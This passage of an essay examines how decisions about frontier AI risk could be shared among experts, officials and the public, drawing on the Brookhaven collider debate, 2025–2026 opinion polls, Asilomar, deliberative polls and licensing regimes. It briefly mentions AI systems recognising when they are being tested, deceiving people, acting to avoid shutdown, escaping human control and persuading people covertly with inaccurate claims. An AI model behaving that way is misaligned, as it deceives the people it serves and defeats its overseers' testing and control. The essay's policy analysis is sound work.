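In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. One worry was that the collider could create a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate, including Wit Busza, who led one of the collider's experiments. One of their main arguments was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

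A second team, which included physicists at the European laboratory CERN, used astronomical evidence to calculate that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 50 million, and considered this reassuring. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). With six billion people then alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the first team's most cautious limit allows 60,000. Nobody would approve an ordinary physics experiment that was expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that a standard consistent with existing radiation policy would limit the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

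These were upper limits, and Kent did not claim that the true risk was close to them. He objected that the physicists had called a number small without asking how many expected deaths it implied. Before anyone planned a risky experiment, he wanted people, including experts with no stake in it, to agree on how much risk was acceptable.

An estimate of a very small risk also depends on the calculation being right, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion risk of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they calculated. Outside reviewers can reduce this risk by checking the argument for flaws.

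The collider started up in 2000 and nothing terrible happened. Its defenders could rely on well-tested laws of physics and a natural experiment that had run for billions of years, and AI developers have neither. The defenders also believed the danger was practically zero. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is over 30,000 times the limit at which Compton said he would have stopped.

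## What does the public want, and does deliberation change it?

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down and obey safety rules that someone outside the companies enforces. Far fewer would ban more powerful AI if they could have strict rules instead. Pollsters can ask about these plans because the companies announce them, whereas the physicists who worried in 1942 about igniting the atmosphere could not have asked the public because the bomb was secret.

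### Slow down or stop?

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the overall share at 63% in February. The summer's AI break-ins therefore did not obviously raise that share, although Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose.

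The view that AI is moving "too fast" leaves open what should be done about it. Pollsters asked about that too, in surveys including *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) and *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025). *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes another poll, by the firm Blue Rose Research. The share of Americans who would stop AI ranged from 21% to 63%, depending on the question.

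| Source | Who answered | What they chose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | 63% |
| Teslo | Just over 2,000 adults | Pressing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Never developing superhuman AI | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, one of four options | 30% |
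| AI Policy Institute | The same likely voters | The same temporary ban, over mandatory safety standards | 21% |

In the first and last rows, the same people were asked about the same ban. Mandatory standards also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%, which made them the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each alternative in a head-to-head comparison. The 63% who chose a ban over no regulation were therefore mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. The institute found the same pattern for local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

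In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Blue Rose's button probably attracted more support because pressing an imaginary button requires no sacrifice and presumably stops China as well, an option no government has.

People view superhuman AI more negatively than AI in general. In Bryson Gillette's survey, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% opposed developing it under current conditions. Of the full sample, 30% said it should never be developed, and the rest of the opponents first wanted proof that people could control it and make it safe. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. When Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters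 a blunter question a year later, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

Many people also dislike what the companies would count as success. In the Blue Rose poll, 65% rejected a world without work and only 20% welcomed it. The less people value success, the smaller the chance of disaster they should accept for it, so people who see the end of work as a loss should accept less risk than the companies would. But two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

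### How firm are these opinions?

Several sponsors of these polls have an interest in the results. The Future of Life Institute, which published Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, campaigns against superintelligence, and the AI Policy Institute favours regulation. Before answering, Bryson Gillette's respondents read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The text gave some balance by mentioning both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but it also made a fast and dangerous development easier to imagine.

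Pollsters without such an interest got broadly similar answers. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025). Sponsor bias is therefore unlikely to explain the general wish for caution.

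Polls are less reliable on the details. Among the approaches Bryson Gillette's respondents supported most were regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before release, and regulating it "like software". Governments treat drugs and software very differently, so many people were probably agreeing with whatever sounded sensible. This tendency may also have raised the AI Policy Institute's most striking result, that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question left out what such a switch would cost and whether anyone knows how to build one.

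Fear of extinction is especially sensitive to wording. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37% of respondents were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac later reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival, 38% of them "very" concerned. Some of the increase may be real, after 18 months of alarming news, but it is also easier to agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it could end the human race. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said AI agents acting on their own.

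Even the effect of age is unclear. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of development than people over 60. The questions differed, and the institute's respondents came from online panels that anyone can join.

AI is also a low priority for most voters. Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last among 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, was launching the organisation that sponsored the poll, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result. Yet in May, 77% of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to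 Balara (2026) in *Fox News Poll*. Both results can be true, because people can consider AI regulation urgent and still care more about prices or health care. A politician who ignores AI may therefore lose few votes, even if large majorities tell pollsters it is urgent.

A low priority also suggests that many people haven't thought much about AI and could change their minds. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that learning more makes people more worried. Respondents scored higher if they said that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who believe those things will naturally see more danger.

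### Wanting a say and wanting to decide

Anthropic, one of the companies developing frontier AI, commissioned the largest survey. In late 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about AI (Anthropic, 2026).

| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
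| AI companies | 15% |

The sample was 24 times as large as AP-NORC's, so its margin of sampling error was smaller (0.6 points instead of 2.9). A larger sample doesn't correct errors from question wording or from who joins an online panel. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate how few people trust its industry. Quinnipiac found similar distrust, with 74% having little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

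Only a fifth of Americans trust the federal government to make decisions about AI, yet 71% in the same survey wanted it to be involved in developing and regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can reasonably want the government to oversee AI even if they don't trust it to make good decisions.

In the poll Gold described, voters of both parties said that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. But when Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest. These answers are consistent if people want control over those who decide but don't want to read the safety reports themselves. A citizen might want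 parliament to be able to stop a project or dismiss a bad regulator, and be happy to leave the testing to specialists.

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse concluded that many Americans have little wish to take part in politics but want to be sure that decision-makers are not serving themselves. On this reading, people who want public control of AI are not asking for a referendum on every model, and trusting independent experts does not mean they are content to leave the decision to experts employed by an AI company.

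### Opinion in other countries

The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries (reported in GZERO Media, 2026). Respondents in the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society. Respondents in Nigeria had the most positive views, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil. People in these four countries often hoped for economic growth and better opportunities.

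Many Europeans have not made up their minds about AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey of nearly 14,000 people. In the survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already bad for society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. But in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know.

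People tend to trust their own governments to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27% trusted China, and 53% trusted the European Union. Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives a median of 55% for people's own governments, with a high of 89% in India.

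These surveys covered AI in general. A Nigerian who hopes AI will bring better schools has not agreed to a risk of extinction, and might accept more or less risk than an American would. But the results undermine any claim that American opinion, cautious or not, represents everyone exposed to the danger.

### Asilomar and the Cambridge board

Pollsters usually collect the opinions people already have. Finding out what people would want after studying a question takes longer. One of the best-known attempts to do this concerned a technology that its own inventors had paused.

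In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, or that would insert genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

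About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how research could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They deferred the most dangerous experiments. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for accidents, which helped persuade some of those who had resisted any rules.

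The scientists had acted before anyone was hurt, but they had also chosen which questions to discuss. They largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Journalists attended, but the people who lived near the laboratories had no vote. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

Members of the public took part in the decision in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a crowded hearing in June 1976, on the day the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued its guidelines. Harvard biologists spoke on both sides. The city council then asked for a three-month pause, and the city manager appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom did research in molecular biology. They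 included a heating-oil dealer who had once been mayor, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer and the philosopher of science Sheldon Krimsky, who later criticized the National Academies' review of GM crops.

The board met for more than 100 hours over several months. It questioned scientists from both camps, visited laboratories and held a mock trial in which the two sides could challenge each other. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. These included a city biohazards committee, tests to confirm that the bacteria had not picked up resistance to antibiotics, and health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council made the rules law the next month.

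The members judged whether the precautions were good enough for the people who would live beside the laboratory, though they did not estimate the probability of an epidemic better than the biologists could. In their report, they argued that such decisions should not be left to the "inner circles of the scientific establishment". The outcome also counts against the fear that laypeople will always ban what they don't understand.

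Decades of recombinant DNA research have not produced the epidemic people feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 as experiments showed less danger than expected. The precautions were probably stricter than necessary, though nobody could have known that in 1974. They did not drive the industry away. Biogen moved to Cambridge in 1982, and the city became one of the world's main centres for biotechnology.

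This approach is harder to apply to AI. The NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke the rules, but AI companies raise their own money. Biologists could also test the danger in stages, for instance by giving mice bacteria that carried virus genes. Developers can test AI in stages too, but a test of a weaker system may reveal little about a stronger one that can recognise when it is being tested.

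### Before and after

Cambridge's board was small and handpicked, and nobody recorded its members' opinions at the start. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, select participants and track their opinions better. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite its members to read balanced briefings, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts with opposing views. They survey the same people again at the end.

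South Korea used a similar process in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel them, but construction was already well under way. The government stopped work for three months while 471 citizens studied the arguments.

| Opinion on the reactors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finish them | 36.6% | 57.2% |
| Abandon them | 27.6% | 39.4% |
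| Undecided | 35.8% | 3.3% |

When the citizens had to choose a side, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors. The government accepted the result, though it went against the president's promise. But 53% of the citizens also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run, so they had not simply become supporters of it.

Support for finishing the reactors rose by 20.6 percentage points, and support for abandoning them by 11.8. Among people with an opinion, 57% (36.6 out of 64.2) favored finishing the reactors at the start and 59% did at the end. The main overall effect was therefore to help undecided people choose, and they split roughly the same way as everyone else. There was no control group, so news during those months could also have changed some minds.

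Deliberation can reverse opinions too. In *America in One Room*, a deliberative poll in Dallas in 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a $1,000 savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. A control group that did not attend changed much less, so the event probably caused most of these changes.

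Panels on AI have mostly considered narrower questions than whether anyone should build superhuman systems. In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each weighed an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. They put accuracy first for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations at least as much weight in hiring and criminal justice. In 2024, Belgium asked 60 people chosen by lot to advise on AI policy over three weekends.

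AI companies have run larger exercises. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes two forums that Meta held in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The model Anthropic then trained on the results was less biased in some respects than one trained on the company's own principles. Participants voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to deliberation.

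American poll respondents, the Cambridge board and the Korean citizens all favoured conditions over a ban, so the best guess is that an informed public would want the same for superhuman AI. But none of these exercises shows what it would decide. A nuclear reactor or a biology laboratory cannot kill everyone, and the citizens in Cambridge and Korea could rely on engineers and scientists who understood the technology far better than anyone understands superhuman AI.

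### GM Nation

Britain's *GM Nation?* debate shows what can happen when people decide for themselves whether to take part. In summer 2003, the government invited everyone to discuss genetically modified (GM) crops before it decided whether to allow them. People held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, and 86% were unhappy about eating GM food.

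Researchers including Nick Pidgeon and Wouter Poortinga surveyed a representative sample of 1,363 people soon afterwards. About 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and roughly 40% did neither. The public did lean against GM food, but much less strongly than the questionnaires suggested. People with no firm opinion seldom attend meetings about crops, so most of them did not take part in the debate.

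The organisers had partly foreseen this problem. They also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement in the issue, who met twice in small groups, two weeks apart. These people became more worried about the risks as they learned more, but also more open to some benefits, such as medical uses and help for poor countries.

Any open consultation on AI would have the same weakness. More than 133,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence, which shows that many people feel strongly but not how many agree. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries in 2025, but all of them were users of its chatbot. A random sample of 1,000 people would be a better guide to public opinion than either.

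### Who chooses the experts?

Whoever organises a panel can influence its answer by choosing the question and the witnesses. A company that asks how its chatbot should talk to people won't learn whether they want it to build a more powerful one. The usual remedy is to share control of the panel with opponents. In South Korea, supporters and critics of nuclear power each prepared part of the briefing material, and their disputes over it at times nearly ended the process. Such disputes are a good sign because they suggest that neither side controlled what the citizens read. A panel on AI would need to share control in this way between safety researchers who want a pause and developers who don't.

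Discussion can also make people more extreme. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put 63 people into small groups of either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs. After discussing issues such as climate change, most groups held more extreme views than their members had before, and the two cities were further apart. Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people with different opinions and having moderators keep anyone from dominating. The results from Dallas suggest that this approach can work.

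A more basic objection is that nobody elected the participants. Estlund's question to the experts, "what makes you boss?", applies equally to 50 citizens who have spent a few weekends studying a briefing book. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if a small panel decides, everyone else has to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove.

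This objection is statistically sound for small groups. Even with perfect random selection, the margin of error for a panel of 50 is about 14 percentage points, so a 60–40 vote could easily go against what the public would have decided after the same process. For a panel of 471, the margin is about 4.5 points. Selection is also rarely perfect, because most invitees decline and organisers can correct only for traits they know about, such as age and education.

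The best reply is that a panel can advise without ruling. If parliament and the public can read a panel's reasons and still reject its advice, nobody has to defer blindly. Other citizens can then learn from the panel's conclusion what people like them thought after hearing both sides, which they can't learn from a poll. Cambridge's board worked this way, with the elected council turning its advice into law. But advice is easy to ignore. Less than a year after *GM Nation?*, the British government conditionally approved a GM maize. The only reason no farmer grew it commercially was that the manufacturer withdrew it.

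Panels should also stick to questions that citizens can answer, such as whether a 1% chance of an AI system escaping human control would be acceptable in return for particular benefits, who should receive those benefits, and how much evidence a company should have to produce. A few weekends of study won't enable laypeople to estimate how likely such an escape is, when even specialists disagree badly about it.

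### Can AI change what people think about AI?

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks there may be too little time for a worldwide series of citizens' assemblies. She proposes starting with a consultation in which AI systems ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it must never do. This would produce a first draft, which people would correct in online discussions moderated by AI. Citizens' assemblies would revise it later if time allowed. She admits that AI models tend to hold more extreme values than the average person and may flatten the differences between cultures.

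AI can be a capable mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a language model write statements of a group's shared view. British participants preferred these to human mediators' statements 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

But AI can also be a capable advocate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that AI persuaded mainly by supplying large numbers of factual claims. The methods that made it more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. People in these conversations may therefore feel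 better informed while learning things that aren't true.

Secret persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

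A change of that size would reduce the share who would press Blue Rose's button from 58% to 37%. Opinions about AI may be harder to change than opinions about an economic policy, especially if people know that an AI company runs the chatbot. Or they may be easier to change, because most people have thought less about AI. In a real debate, people would also hear from the companies' opponents, some of whom would use AI themselves.

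This is a serious problem for consultations on the companies' own platforms. A company that asks a billion users whether the law should restrict it has a strong interest in the answer, and its chatbot could sway them by the way it explains the issue first. Outside researchers could check for this by giving some users only a fixed list of questions and comparing their answers with those of users who talked to the chatbot. If the answers differed greatly, the consultation would have measured the chatbot's influence as well as the public's opinion.

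## How could the decision be shared between experts, officials and the public?

A decision about a dangerous technology involves four jobs that different people can do: estimating the danger, deciding how much of it is acceptable, holding the power to stop a project, and answering for mistakes. AI companies now do most of the first three themselves. The table shows who would do each job under five other arrangements.

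| Arrangement | Estimates the danger | Sets the acceptable level | Can stop a project | Answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | The company, checked by agency staff | The legislature in outline, the agency in detail | The agency | The agency's heads, to the legislature and courts |
| Legislature | Expert advisers and witnesses | Legislators | Legislators, by passing a law | Legislators, at the next election |
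| Referendum | Whichever experts voters believe | Voters | Voters, if the question reaches the ballot | Nobody in particular |
| Citizens' panel with a formal role | Experts the organisers invite | Panel members | The panel if its decision binds, otherwise whoever it advises | Whoever set up the panel |
| International agreement | Inspectors and national agencies | The governments in charge | Member governments | Each government, to its own voters if it has any |

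### A licensing agency

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine, and a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor. Congress gave both agencies their mandates in general terms. The law on reactors requires "adequate protection" of the public without giving a number, so in 1986 the commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, which makes the limit about 1 in 2 million a year. A few appointed commissioners had decided for the whole country how much risk was acceptable, which is a question of values. For AI, a legislature could set the limit and leave the agency to judge whether a company meets it.

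The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants an agency like the FDA for AI. In the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (Shapira), he argued that the law would list unacceptable harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and a company would have to convince independent experts that its system would not cause them. The law would not need to define superintelligence. His opponent, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, replied that regulators seldom ask anyone to prove that a disaster won't happen. Aviation regulators, for example, check that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. Ball seems right that such standards are missing, but that is a poor reason to let a company go ahead, because without them it cannot know that its system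 is safe.

Ball also expected politics to widen the agency's job. Industries threatened by AI would demand rules against job losses and use the agency to block useful changes. The agency could also become too close to the companies it regulates. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would be under even more pressure to rely on the companies, since they have the models, the computers and many of the specialists. Giving outside testers a legal right of access would reduce this dependence but not end it.

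Ball would rather rely on lawsuits against reckless companies, but he conceded that these don't work well for the largest disasters. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, the victims could bankrupt its maker and still recover only a small part of their losses, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue.

Speed is a more practical problem. The FDA aims to review most new drugs within about ten months, which is longer than the lead any AI company has over its rivals. But it can move faster, and it authorised the first American COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the application. An AI agency could save time if the legislature had already set the acceptable level of risk, because then only the testing would have to be done quickly. It could also supervise companies continuously, as bank regulators do, instead of approving each new version of a model.

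Rost points out that handing power to experts works only while the public's representatives can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. This is difficult if the rules are secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company could train a model to pass a published test. But the amount of risk a model is allowed to pose doesn't need to be secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, publishes its safety goals but keeps the details of plant security confidential.

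### What binds developers in December 2026

Existing rules fall well short of Tegmark's proposal.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties of frontier developers | Can officials stop a model under these rules? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Yes, they can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market |
| California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, summarise risks from internal use | No, they can only seek fines |
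| New York | Similar duties, from 1 January 2027 | No, they can only seek fines |
| US federal government | None, but a request for access before release | No |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register public services such as chatbots | Yes, including for political content |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties in the table began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission's 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change these duties.

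The European and Chinese rules both focus on what companies offer to the public. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research largely escapes them, although an unreleased model can also do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers internal use but only requires companies to send the state summaries of their own risk assessments. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect the same month calls for closer monitoring of AI risks, but the country's binding rules still mostly cover content, labelling and data.

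President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Yet the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days that month, so it evidently had other ways to restrict them. Such interventions are harder for companies and citizens to predict and challenge than a licensing decision made under published rules.

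Members of Congress proposed stronger laws in 2026. A House bill proposed after the attack on Hugging Face would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports, with the strictest duties for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give companies a legal duty to take care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

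Whether that would be a good exchange depends on the federal agency. One national rule is simpler than fifty state rules, and the power to block models is much stronger than any power California has. But if the agency were timid or captured by the industry, the states could no longer compensate with their own laws.

### Parliaments and referendums

A legislature can also decide for itself whether to allow a technology, after experts have assessed the risk, and leave individual cases to a regulator. In 2015 the British Parliament voted on mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses a small amount of a third person's DNA to prevent inherited disease. A scientific panel had reviewed the safety evidence three times, and the fertility regulator had consulted the public. The House of Commons approved the treatment by 382 votes to 128, and the regulator now decides which clinics may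 offer it and to which patients.

That vote came after years of preparation, and the technology endangered few people. A legislature facing superhuman AI would have less time and would need its own source of technical advice. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. Members of Congress now depend more on outside experts, including those who work for AI companies.

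Referendums let voters make the final decision, but the result can depend on things other than the technology. In 1978 Austria held one on whether to start up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. Voters rejected the plant by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and it never opened.

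American voters decided a local question about AI in November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict the building of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

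The effects of data centres on bills and air quality are sensible subjects for a local vote, because they fall on the people voting. The results are much weaker evidence of what voters think about frontier AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still not want a data centre next door, and many data centres also store photographs and stream films. Such measures probably reach the ballot mainly where opponents are already organised, so the results can't be generalised to the whole country. A company that loses in one town can also build in another, and most of the people affected by the finished AI system will live elsewhere.

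A referendum on superhuman AI would face the problem of inattention too, since AI is a low priority for most voters. Oregon has tried to remedy this by having a panel of about 20 randomly chosen voters study a ballot measure for several days. The state prints the panel's findings in the pamphlet it sends to voters, who still decide but can read what people like them concluded after hearing both sides. Even with such a panel, a ballot with only two options would be a poor way to learn what people want from AI, because many who would choose a ban over no rules would prefer strict rules to either.

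### How much power should a citizens' panel have?

Companies and governments often say that they have involved the public, which can mean almost anything. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale to measure how much power a company or government has given up. The examples in the table apply the scale to the question of how safe a model must be before release.

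| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company sets the safety limit |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Writes the decision | The panel's limit takes effect unless the company vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the panel's limit if this is feasible |
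| 4 | Starts automatically | Every model above a certain capability triggers a new binding process |
| 5 | Controls the process itself | Democratic bodies decide when and how to hold such processes |

Anthropic's 2023 exercise in writing chatbot principles with the public reached level 1 at most. The company adapted the results for a research model and later used one of the principles in training a model it released. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual social media posts, because its rulings bind the company, but its opinions on general policy are only advice. The board was never meant to represent the public. The scale measures how much power a company has handed over. Giving more power to a body that is unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy to manipulate would make things worse, so Ovadya and colleagues assess those qualities separately.

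Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for democratic control when a decision affects outsiders, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. Superhuman AI clearly meets all three conditions. They give two answers to the objection that democracy would slow AI down and help undemocratic rivals: well-designed processes can be quick, and democratic countries say they want to stay ahead to protect democratic values. The second answer is fair, but it wouldn't help a country that lost the race. The first is more useful because citizens can decide before a model exists how much risk is acceptable.

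For a decision this large, level 2 seems the best fit, with an elected legislature holding the veto instead of the company. A panel of citizens would propose the acceptable level of risk, and the legislature would have to adopt it or explain in public why not. This keeps the advice from being quietly ignored, and voters can still remove whoever made the final decision. Ireland went further on abortion by letting voters make the final decision themselves. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended lifting a near-total ban, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018.

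### Getting the right science

All these arrangements leave open how experts and citizens should work together. The traditional answer was to take turns. Under a procedure the US National Research Council described in 1983, scientists identified a hazard, estimated people's exposure to it and the harm from each dose, and combined the results into a summary. Officials and the public then argued about what to do.

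The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) rejected this sequence. It concluded that scientists often answered the wrong question because nobody had asked the people affected what they needed to know. The report argued that getting the science right is not enough without also "getting the right science". It recommended that citizens help define the problem before scientists analyse it, and that the two groups keep correcting each other. Citizens might raise a danger the scientists had left out, and the scientists' results might change what the citizens worried about.

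The plan to bury American nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada is one of the report's main examples. The government had spent billions of dollars studying whether the site would leak. Many Nevadans were asking why their state, which had no nuclear power plants and had already hosted the country's nuclear tests, should take everyone else's waste. No one had made a convincing case that the country needed a permanent site soon, since regulators considered surface storage safe well into the next century. More studies of leaks could not resolve either objection, and thirty years after the report the mountain still holds no waste.

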